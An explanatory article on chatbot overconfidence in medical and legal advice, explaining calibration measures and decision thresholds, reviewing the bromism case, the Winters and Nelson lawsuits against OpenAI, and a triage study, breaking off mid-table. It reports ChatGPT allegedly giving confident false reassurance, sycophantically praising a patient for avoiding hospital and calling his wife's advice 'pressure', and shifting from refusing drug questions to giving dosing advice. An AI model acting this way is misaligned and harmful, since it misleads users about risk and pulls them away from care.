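# Overconfident AI advice in health and law, and the harm of acting on it

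## What confidence and calibration mean when advice leads to action

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a search engine, such as whether a chest pain can wait until Monday or whether a settlement offer is fair. Many of the answers are right, but wrong ones are often written just as fluently, and a reader without training in the field has little way to tell the difference. Researchers call a system overconfident when the confidence it states or implies is higher than the rate at which its answers are correct. In health and law, people act on the answers, and some actions, such as signing a settlement, can be hard to undo.

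Overconfident health advice from chatbots could mislead many people. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), though that count includes people who want help with an exercise routine. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34% use chatbots for health, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last group is the most exposed to a confident mistake, because a clinician may never see the question.

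The figures for law are smaller. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey that JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6% of them used the chatbot alone, so most had some other source that might catch an error. But chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

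### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days when they forecast a 60% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they give.

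A model's accuracy doesn't determine its calibration. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while one that always states 100% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, though far more accurate. Two equally accurate models can also differ a good deal in usefulness. If both are right nine times in ten, but only one states low confidence in the answer it gets wrong, that model's user knows which answer to check.

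Calibration is measured over many answers, so it is a limited guide for a person with a single question. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the mathematics, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that two forecasters can give probabilities of 60% and 30% for the same day and both be calibrated, because each number averages over a different set of days. They also describe a disease predictor that is well calibrated across the whole population but badly calibrated for patients with a particular medical history. If that group is small, its errors hardly change the overall calibration figure, and the patients in it have no way to find out that the predictor is less reliable for them.

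### Three signals, and the one that users see

To measure calibration, a researcher needs to judge whether each answer was correct and have a number for how confident the model was in it. The confidence number is harder to get because a language model has at least three kinds of signal that could count as confidence.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. Either figure applies only to one exact wording, and if a claim can be phrased in ten ways, its probability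 is spread across all ten.

Verbalised confidence is confidence that a model expresses in its text, as a number or in words ("I am 80% sure"), usually only when asked. Such a number is generated text like the rest of the answer, not a reading from an internal gauge. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on human writing teaches a model how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. In an audit of chatbots on Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Meta AI's chatbot treated a disputed point about a 2018 amendment as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. It had missed that the court had since recalled the relevant ruling.

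The third signal is the AI's behaviour, meaning whether it hedges, expresses doubt or refuses to answer. Users see this without having to ask, and most judge the AI's confidence by it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that good calibration in one signal does not guarantee it in another. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five openly available models on four question sets and changed only the text placed before each answer when they measured its token probabilities. Average token confidence in the same answers went from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change also reversed which was better calibrated, token or verbalised confidence. A claim that a model "knows" how sure it is therefore means little without stating which signal was measured and how.

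Users of a chatbot see only the generated text, not the token probabilities behind it. For commercial models, even researchers often cannot access those probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. Most tests of commercial chatbots therefore ask the model to state its confidence as a number. That is a reasonable substitute, but a patient who asks about a rash without requesting a number will probably have to judge the chatbot's confidence from its tone. Much of the evidence on calibration thus concerns a signal that ordinary users do not see, and applying findings about a stated 90% to an assured paragraph is an inference.

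### Putting a number on it

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 70 of them right. Researchers have three common ways to score it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It then averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each gap by the number of answers in the bin. Here every answer falls into one bin, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

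The Brier score is the squared difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all answers, so a lower score is better. Each of the 70 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the model had stated 70% for every answer, the contributions would have been 0.09 and 0.49, and the average 0.21.

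The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap, and this is no accident. If a model states q when the true probability is p, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the model states the right one. Gopalan and Hu give the general form of this split. The first term disappears only when q equals p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The split also gives a baseline for judging how bad a score is. On questions with four options, a person who guesses at random and always states 25% will score 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 200 such questions, and five of them scored worse than that.

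AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. In the example, every answer carries the same 90% confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

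The three measures can disagree, as a few variations on the example show. In each row, the model gives the same 100 answers and gets the same 70 right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 100% on those first 50, 80% on the other 50 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

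The second row has no calibration error, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports an example with real data. In its test of triage advice, a fixed forecast that ignored the patient had an ECE of only 0.009, but its Brier score was worse than the best model's, 0.730 against 0.610 (on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2).

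The last row has the opposite defect, where confidence ranks the answers well but the numbers are all too high. AUROC cannot detect this because it depends only on the order of the numbers, which is why *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) warns against using it as a measure of calibration in medicine. In an extreme case from mathematics, reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by saying 50% every time, yet its AUROC was a respectable 0.714.

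Current models show a similar but milder pattern on medical questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 examination questions and asked for a probability on each option. It assigned an average probability of 97.3% to the option it chose but was right 82.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.146 and an AUROC of 0.801. Of its 237 errors, 180 had a stated confidence of 90% or more, so someone who double-checked only the answers below 90% would have missed about three-quarters of the errors.

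Better calibration is possible. Jev, named in the title of *Jev in Medicine*, is a different type of model that writes no text and returns a probability for each option in a fixed list. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev assigned a probability of 90% or more to 877 answers. Those probabilities averaged 98.2%, and 98.3% of the answers were right. On Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's questions, however, Jev was somewhat overconfident and less accurate than GPT-6 Sol. Both tests also supplied the possible answers, which a patient describing symptoms cannot do.

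Models' overconfidence also depends on how hard the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were underconfident on the easiest question sets and most overconfident on the hardest, as people tend to be. One task asked for a person's age at death, to within a year, given only their sex and current age. The models stated 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. If this pattern holds for medical and legal questions, a model's confidence will be least reliable in unusual cases, where the user most needs a warning. Part of the cause is that developers tend to train and grade models in ways that reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

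### From a wrong probability to a wrong act

A calibration error does harm only if it changes what somebody does. Whether it changes the decision depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting, which set the probability threshold at which the better choice switches.

Suppose a person with a worrying symptom is deciding whether to go to an emergency department. A visit would involve 5 units of harm, counting money, time and discomfort. Staying home during an emergency would cause 100 units of harm, which a visit would prevent. The expected harm of staying home is 100 times the probability of an emergency, so it equals the harm of a visit when that probability is 5%. The person should go if the probability is higher than that.

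Now suppose a chatbot puts the danger at 2% when it is really 10%. At 2%, the expected cost of staying home is 2 units, so the person stays. The true expected cost is 10 units, twice the cost of the visit. The chatbot was 98% sure that nothing serious was wrong and should have been 90% sure. That eight-point gap is modest, but it matters because it crosses the threshold above which the person should go. A gap twice as wide, between 40% and 56%, would have changed nothing, because the person should go in either case. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of decisions that depend on the weather, makes the general point that forecasts need to be well calibrated near the probability at which the options have equal expected costs.

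Thresholds also differ between people. Someone who will lose a day's wages and face a large bill may put the cost of a visit at 20 units, which makes their threshold 20%. At the same true 10% probability of danger, that person is justified in staying at home. An accurate probability helps both people decide, while a flat instruction to go or stay can suit only one of them.

The same calculation applies to legal advice, with outcomes measured in money. Suppose a motion (a formal request to a court) would bring $50,000 if it succeeds and cost $5,000 in fees and penalties if it fails. The expected value of filing is 50,000p − 5,000(1 − p) dollars, where p is the probability of success. This is positive when p is above 5,000/55,000, or 9.1%. If a chatbot puts the chance of success at 60%, filing appears to be worth $28,000. But if the real chance is 2%, perhaps because the argument relies on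 a court decision that does not exist, the expected value of filing is −$3,900.

If the true chance had been 30%, the stated 60% would still have been badly overconfident, but filing would still have been right, with an expected gain of $11,500. If the other side offers $20,000 to settle, however, filing the motion is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 45.5%. A litigant who believes the 60% figure would turn down $20,000 for an expected gain of $11,500. Whether the same overconfident answer does harm can therefore depend on whether the litigant has a settlement offer.

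### Errors in the other direction

A model that always leans towards caution can also do harm. If the figures in the health example are reversed, so that the answer states 10% and the true danger is 2%, the person goes to hospital and gives up 5 units to avoid an expected loss of 2. In medicine this is called over-triage, advice to seek more urgent care than the condition needs, and the opposite error is under-triage. The unnecessary visit is a net loss of 3 units, compared with 5 for the wrongly reassured patient. Over-triage therefore does less harm per person here, but it can easily do more in total if it is common. In law, a litigant who is told the chance of winning is 5% when it is 30% gives up an expected $11,500.

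Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both kinds of error on a legal task. Models read a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, then choose which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. Demir removed the correct statement from 1,670 of the 5,314 items, making "none of these" the right answer. Six generative models of the kind behind chatbots still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev did so in 30%, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the items that did contain the correct statement, compared with fewer than 8% for each generative model.

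Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six, Jev picked a wrong statement about 130 fewer times when no statement was correct, and abstained needlessly at least 660 more times when one was. Counting only those two errors, Jev's caution is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about five times as much harm as an extra lookup. Demir knew of no empirical estimate of that ratio for legal research. It must be well above five for someone whose claim depends on the citation.

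People also make both mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), expert quiz players competed alongside AI teammates that displayed a confidence score. The players did not use correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and deferred to wrong ones in 1.7%. When the players and the AI disagreed, going by the stated confidence was little better than chance. Most patients and litigants, unlike quiz experts, cannot judge an answer from their own knowledge, so the balance between the two mistakes may well be different for them.

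A blanket warning does not solve the problem, because advice to consult a professional gives no information about a particular answer if every answer includes it. Imagine 100 people with symptoms, ten of whom have an emergency. If a chatbot tells all of them that the symptom might be serious, each person's estimated risk stays at 10%. By the costs above, all 100 should go to hospital, at a total cost of 500 units. Suppose another chatbot accurately sorts them into 20 people with a 45% risk of an emergency and 80 with a 1.25% risk. The 20 go to hospital, at a cost of 100 units. The 80 stay at home, and the one emergency among them costs another 100, for a total of 200. Nearly all of the saving comes from distinguishing the people at high risk from those at low risk.

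Leaving aside how users react to it, hedging is useful when it is selective, which requires a system to identify the questions it cannot answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's test included 162 examination questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of them.

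## Three users who came to harm after taking health advice from ChatGPT

Doctors and lawyers have described three people who acted on health advice from ChatGPT and came to serious harm. One man poisoned himself with a substitute for table salt, another nearly died of blood clots in his lungs, and a student died of an overdose.

The first case comes from a medical journal, where the doctors who treated the man reported what they saw and measured. The other two come from lawsuits against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. Most of what is public about them comes from the complaints that opened the lawsuits, in which one side sets out what it hopes to prove and its lawyers choose what to quote.

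### Sodium bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements. The first clue came from a blood test, which measured his chloride at 126 millimoles per litre, against a normal range of 98 to 108. His anion gap, the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels, should have been positive but was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. High levels of bromide, which is chemically similar to chloride, make the hospital's standard chloride test read falsely high. After talking to poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was the most likely cause.

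Within a day the man was seeing and hearing things that were not there. After he tried to escape, the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. Doctors gave him intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and over three weeks his chloride reading returned to normal and his psychosis improved. He came off the drug before he went home and was still stable two weeks later. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range.

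Once he was better, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning.

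There is strong evidence that bromide made him ill, because the doctors measured it and he recovered as it left his body. The evidence about ChatGPT's part is much weaker, because Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the chat log and accept that they will never know for certain what the answer was. They also don't know exactly what he asked, how sure the answer sounded or whether he ignored a warning in it, and they can only infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

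The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, and bromide was among its suggestions. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but the doctors repeated the question only once. He may have worded it differently, and ChatGPT's answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

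The repeated answer also points to a fault other than overconfidence. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so a model could give that answer with high confidence and be right. The danger arose because the man applied a true statement to his food. The answer would probably have counted as correct in a test of calibration. Asking about his purpose would have helped, and Eichenberger and colleagues presume a medical professional would have done so.

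When the case became public, an OpenAI spokesperson referred a reporter to the company's terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Those terms rule out using OpenAI's services to diagnose or treat any health condition and warn users against relying on the output as a "sole source". According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the company also said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice. A general warning like the one in the terms could not have alerted this man to the danger of the particular answer he received.

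### Winters v. OpenAI

The second case has a chat record, which the bromide case lacks. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, represents him with two partner organisations. Its *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes dozens of ChatGPT's messages. If accurate, the quotations are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but the lawyers picked them from several hundred messages of medical advice. The rest of the account below is allegation unless stated otherwise.

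Winters fell ill in 2022 and saw a series of doctors, most of whom he says dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he was diagnosed with a bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine and chronic prostatitis. He started using ChatGPT that June, when it ran on the GPT-4o model, and his early medical questions were general. In October he asked why part of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Tech Justice Law alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as his questions grew more frequent and more personal. The complaint includes a chart of this decline, which OpenAI could check against its own logs.

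On 4 June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. Four days later a worse spell forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Church staff called an emergency crew, who examined him and told him his condition appeared stable. He took leave from work and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner.

ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk. He crawled to the bathroom, then sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor. ChatGPT replied with instructions for getting back to the chair and did not advise him to seek urgent care.

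About two weeks before his collapse, ChatGPT wrote that he was "nowhere near the count or depth" of episodes that leaves people permanently bedbound. According to Tech Justice Law, it suggested that he stay in the recliner and regard his condition as serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes. Quartz (2026) reported this as a threshold for getting professional attention. The sentence the lawyers quote is about long-term disability, not about when to see a doctor, and the complaint gives the number in their paraphrase, so a court would need to read the whole exchange.

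Hours before the emergency, Winters told ChatGPT about odd twinges and tenderness in his groin. It replied that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems, and "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July he called an ambulance with chest pain and shortness of breath. The hospital found a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs, and admitted him to intensive care. He survived, but he needed weeks of help to stand, walk and dress, and he says he lost his career and his home.

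A hedge like "very likely" can be of little use. If a reader takes it to mean 90%, a 10% chance of something worse remains. That is twice the 5% threshold in the earlier emergency example, so under that example's assumptions, even a well-calibrated "very likely" would not have justified staying at home. The phrase "not something dangerous" removed the doubt that "very likely" had left.

According to his lawyers, Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT between January and July 2025 whether it was certain that he needed no professional help. He also noticed that ChatGPT had discouraged medication after the episode in church but was now proposing a regimen of antidepressants. ChatGPT acknowledged the change and said that his nervous system had first needed to stabilise without drugs. Questioning a model like this is a poor way to test its advice if the model can produce a fluent justification for either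 position.

ChatGPT also countered his doubts. It had saved notes about him from earlier conversations, including his religious beliefs, and its medical answers came to read like sermons. "God did not design your body to endlessly fail," it wrote in the exchange about his groin. When he admitted he was afraid, it replied that fear "feels like wisdom right now" but is not always the voice of God. When he said people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave" and wrote that most people did not understand it. This was a harmful form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or wants to hear. His congregation was urging him to get the medical check that could have exposed the mistake, and the reply gave him a reason to dismiss their advice. The day after the embolism, when his wife, a registered nurse, wanted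 him to enter a rehabilitation programme, ChatGPT described her advice as "pressure".

Some of the best evidence in the complaint comes from notes that hospital staff wrote while treating him, before there was a lawsuit. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia", and occupational therapists recorded that he had relied on unreliable or incomplete information from ChatGPT. However, only the extracts that his lawyers chose are public.

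The doctors' opinions on what caused the embolism are harder to interpret. Tech Justice Law reports that they attributed the embolism to immobility, but also thought smaller, earlier embolisms might explain the dizziness. If immobility caused the clots, ChatGPT's encouragement to stay in the recliner helped to bring on the disease. If small clots were already causing the dizziness on 4 June, the disease came first, and the harm was that it went untreated for more than five weeks. Winters favours the second version. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* quotes him as saying he had serious symptoms of an embolism "for six weeks". Both versions could be partly true. The immobility also had more than one cause, because by his own account he was often too dizzy to move around the house.

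The suit makes eight legal claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each argued under both strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and negligence. The others are negligence through breach of licensing laws, unfair business practices, invasion of privacy, and a claim that Altman personally took over safety work before GPT-4o's release and did it badly. Winters wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, block requests for diagnosis or treatment, and pause its health products until independent auditors find them safe. Parts of the complaint seem to come from other cases. It includes a reference to a "fatal injury" and a request for damages on behalf of "successors-in-interest", though Winters is alive.

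OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice in first case of its kind*. News outlets appear to have reported no further step in the case since July 2026.

### The death of Sam Nelson

The "first of its kind" label is doubtful, because another family had sued OpenAI over medical advice two months earlier. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that Sam Nelson's parents filed their complaint on 12 May 2026, also in San Francisco. Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025.

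One user who died of an overdose had begun using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. When he first asked how to take drugs safely, it refused to answer. His parents allege that it later gave him detailed advice, and that on the day he died it recommended a dangerous combination of drugs and a dose. Their lawyers also allege, in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, that ChatGPT missed the physical signs that he was dying and did not tell him to get medical help.

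ChatGPT may have gone from refusing to giving advice because its safeguards weakened over a long series of conversations, or because a newer model behaved differently. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model named in the suit, only in May 2024, so an earlier model may have produced the first refusals.

Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports from the complaint that when Nelson's mother asked him whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he answered that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right". If her recollection is right, his trust rested more on what he thought the system had read, and perhaps on years of useful help with schoolwork, than on the tone of any one answer. That help was little evidence that ChatGPT would be reliable on drug interactions.

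There is little doubt about when he died or that he overdosed, but the account of his conversations with ChatGPT comes from the family's lawyers. Their press release lists alcohol among the substances that killed him, but the advice it describes does not include alcohol. ChatGPT could still be at fault, since a warning about alcohol might have saved him, but it is less clear that he died by following its instructions. OpenAI has said that the version he used is no longer available, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*.

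Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought both the Winters and Nelson suits, over the same model and with similar arguments. Lawyers building a series of cases will look for clients whose stories fit it, so the two suits are not independent findings of the same fault.

### Licensing laws and the states' suits

A doctor who gave the advice that Winters describes could lose their licence. Winters's lawyers want the court to treat OpenAI as having practised medicine without a licence, and they rely on two California laws. The older one forbids practising medicine without a certificate. The newer one, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), deals specifically with AI, and the governor signed it on 11 October 2025.

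California already barred unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a health care licence. AB 489 makes those bans enforceable against companies whose AI systems use such terms, in advertising or in the system's functions. It also prohibits any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. The state's licensing boards enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, called it a balanced regulation.

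A chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor would presumably break this law, but one that describes itself as an AI and then gives a confident, wrong diagnosis probably would not, because the law sets no standard for accuracy or for how certain an answer may sound. Tech Justice Law argues for a broader reading, in which ChatGPT implied that it had a licence by assessing Winters with "the authority and confidence of a medical professional". If a court accepted that reading, a model's tone could itself become a legal risk for its developer.

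This case is a poor test of the idea. According to the complaint, AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after the embolism. The older law was already in force, but the lawyers must show that a company practises medicine when its software generates a diagnosis. Proving a violation could help them because, under California's rules of evidence, breaking a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff can create a presumption of negligence. OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken proper care. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI raises similar questions about legal advice.

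OpenAI has since changed its rules. A revision of 29 October 2025, cited by Tech Justice Law, barred people from using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Less than three months later, the company launched ChatGPT Health, which it described as designed "to support, not replace, medical care". Users could reasonably be unsure whether OpenAI wants them to ask ChatGPT about their symptoms.

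State governments have taken a different legal route. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The complaints include allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, along with claims about delusions, violence and suicide. OpenAI has defended its protections for young users and said that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Such suits usually depend on whether a company misled the public about its product, so the states may not have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular person, which is the hardest part for Winters and the Nelson family.

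### What would have happened without the chatbot

The harm a chatbot causes is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the person had turned to something else. In a single case, we can see only what happened.

The man with bromism had decided to give up chloride before he asked ChatGPT, and his diet was already so restrictive that he lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. Without ChatGPT, he might have abandoned the plan, found a harmless substitute, or read about bromide on a website. Eichenberger and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to him. They are surely right, but he might not have asked an expert. People also developed bromism before chatbots existed, and more recent cases have involved dietary supplements and a common cough medicine. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025),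 the AI angle had "stole[n] the stage" from the man's hallucinations, which are arguably more useful to a psychiatrist.

People around Winters were telling him to go to hospital, which suggests that he would have gone sooner without contrary advice. But he had already lost faith in doctors and spent many hours researching his symptoms online before he used ChatGPT, and the emergency crew's assessment on 8 June may also have reassured him. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in his injury, which is easier to prove than that it was the only cause. Nelson might have taken drugs whatever ChatGPT told him, so the court will probably have to decide whether the alleged advice changed what he took or kept him from getting help.

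The same uncertainty applies to good outcomes. *ChatGPT 'uncovered woman's rare condition' after years of misdiagnosis*, a BBC Wales report by Herbert, reports that Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff, spent four years with wrong diagnoses that included anxiety, depression and epilepsy. She says staff warned her they would treat her as a mental health patient if she kept coming back to the emergency department. After a seizure that left her in a coma for three days, she typed her symptoms into ChatGPT, which suggested several conditions, including hereditary spastic paraplegia, a group of rare inherited disorders that weaken and stiffen the leg muscles. She took the idea to her GP, and Her.ie reports that genetic testing confirmed it in August 2025.

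Tesoriere and Winters both felt that doctors had dismissed them, and both gave ChatGPT a long list of symptoms that were hard to explain. Tesoriere received several possible explanations and took one to a doctor, who could test for it. If ChatGPT had been wrong, she would have lost an appointment and perhaps the cost of a test. Winters received one explanation, along with reassurance that he did not need a doctor, so nobody could find the error until he collapsed. Overconfidence is therefore much more dangerous in advice not to seek care than in advice to get a diagnosis checked.

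This is also a problem for one of the remedies Winters wants. If ChatGPT had to refuse every request for a diagnosis, it would have refused Tesoriere's too. A rule that let it suggest possible diagnoses but stopped it from telling users they didn't need care would have allowed the answer she got, while blocking the most harmful answer he got.

We can't tell from either kind of story how often ChatGPT helps or harms. Tesoriere's made the news because the suggestion was correct, and people who took a wrong suggestion to their GP had nothing to tell a reporter. The OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which is an odd place for a case in which AI reduced harm. Harmful cases also go unreported, because a doctor has to ask about chatbots and then write up the case, or a family has to find the chat log and hire a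 lawyer. If someone dies at home after reassuring advice, there may be no sign that a chatbot was involved.

Tech Justice Law cites an earlier OpenAI count of more than 230 million people using ChatGPT for health questions each week. If its advice seriously injured one in every 100 million of them each week, that would be about 120 people a year. If it injured one in a million, that would be about 12,000. The three public cases are compatible with either number.

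Serious illness among users doesn't show how often ChatGPT's advice is wrong either. If one adult in 1,000 gets a disease each year, about 230,000 of 230 million users will get it in a year whatever ChatGPT tells them, and many will have asked it about their symptoms first. Estimating the error rate requires a set of cases with known correct answers, including those ChatGPT gets right. Winters's lawyers cite a test of that kind to support their claim of a wider pattern, but the test examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched six months after he was injured.

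## The test that found ChatGPT Health missing emergencies, and its reanalysis

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing it on written cases with agreed answers. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising people who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. Nature Medicine published the study that February, and the 52% figure received wide press coverage. However, the figure comes from only two illnesses, and a reanalysis found that other chatbots' scores on the same emergencies changed a great deal with the required answer format.

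### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version included only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. For each of these 60 cases, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It also had to give an explanation of up to 150 words and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The researchers instructed it to rely only on the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

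Each vignette came in 16 variants, covering every combination of four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. The researchers entered each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation.

To set the correct urgency levels, one researcher collected clinical guidelines from 56 professional societies, and three physicians then assigned levels separately. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), calls the physicians independent, but all three co-wrote the study, and one of them had collected the guidelines. The physicians gave 30 of the vignettes a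 single correct level and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30, such as C or D for a suspected blood clot in the leg.

### Errors at both ends of the scale

The study's figures of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies are accuracy rates, not error rates. These are the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
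|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
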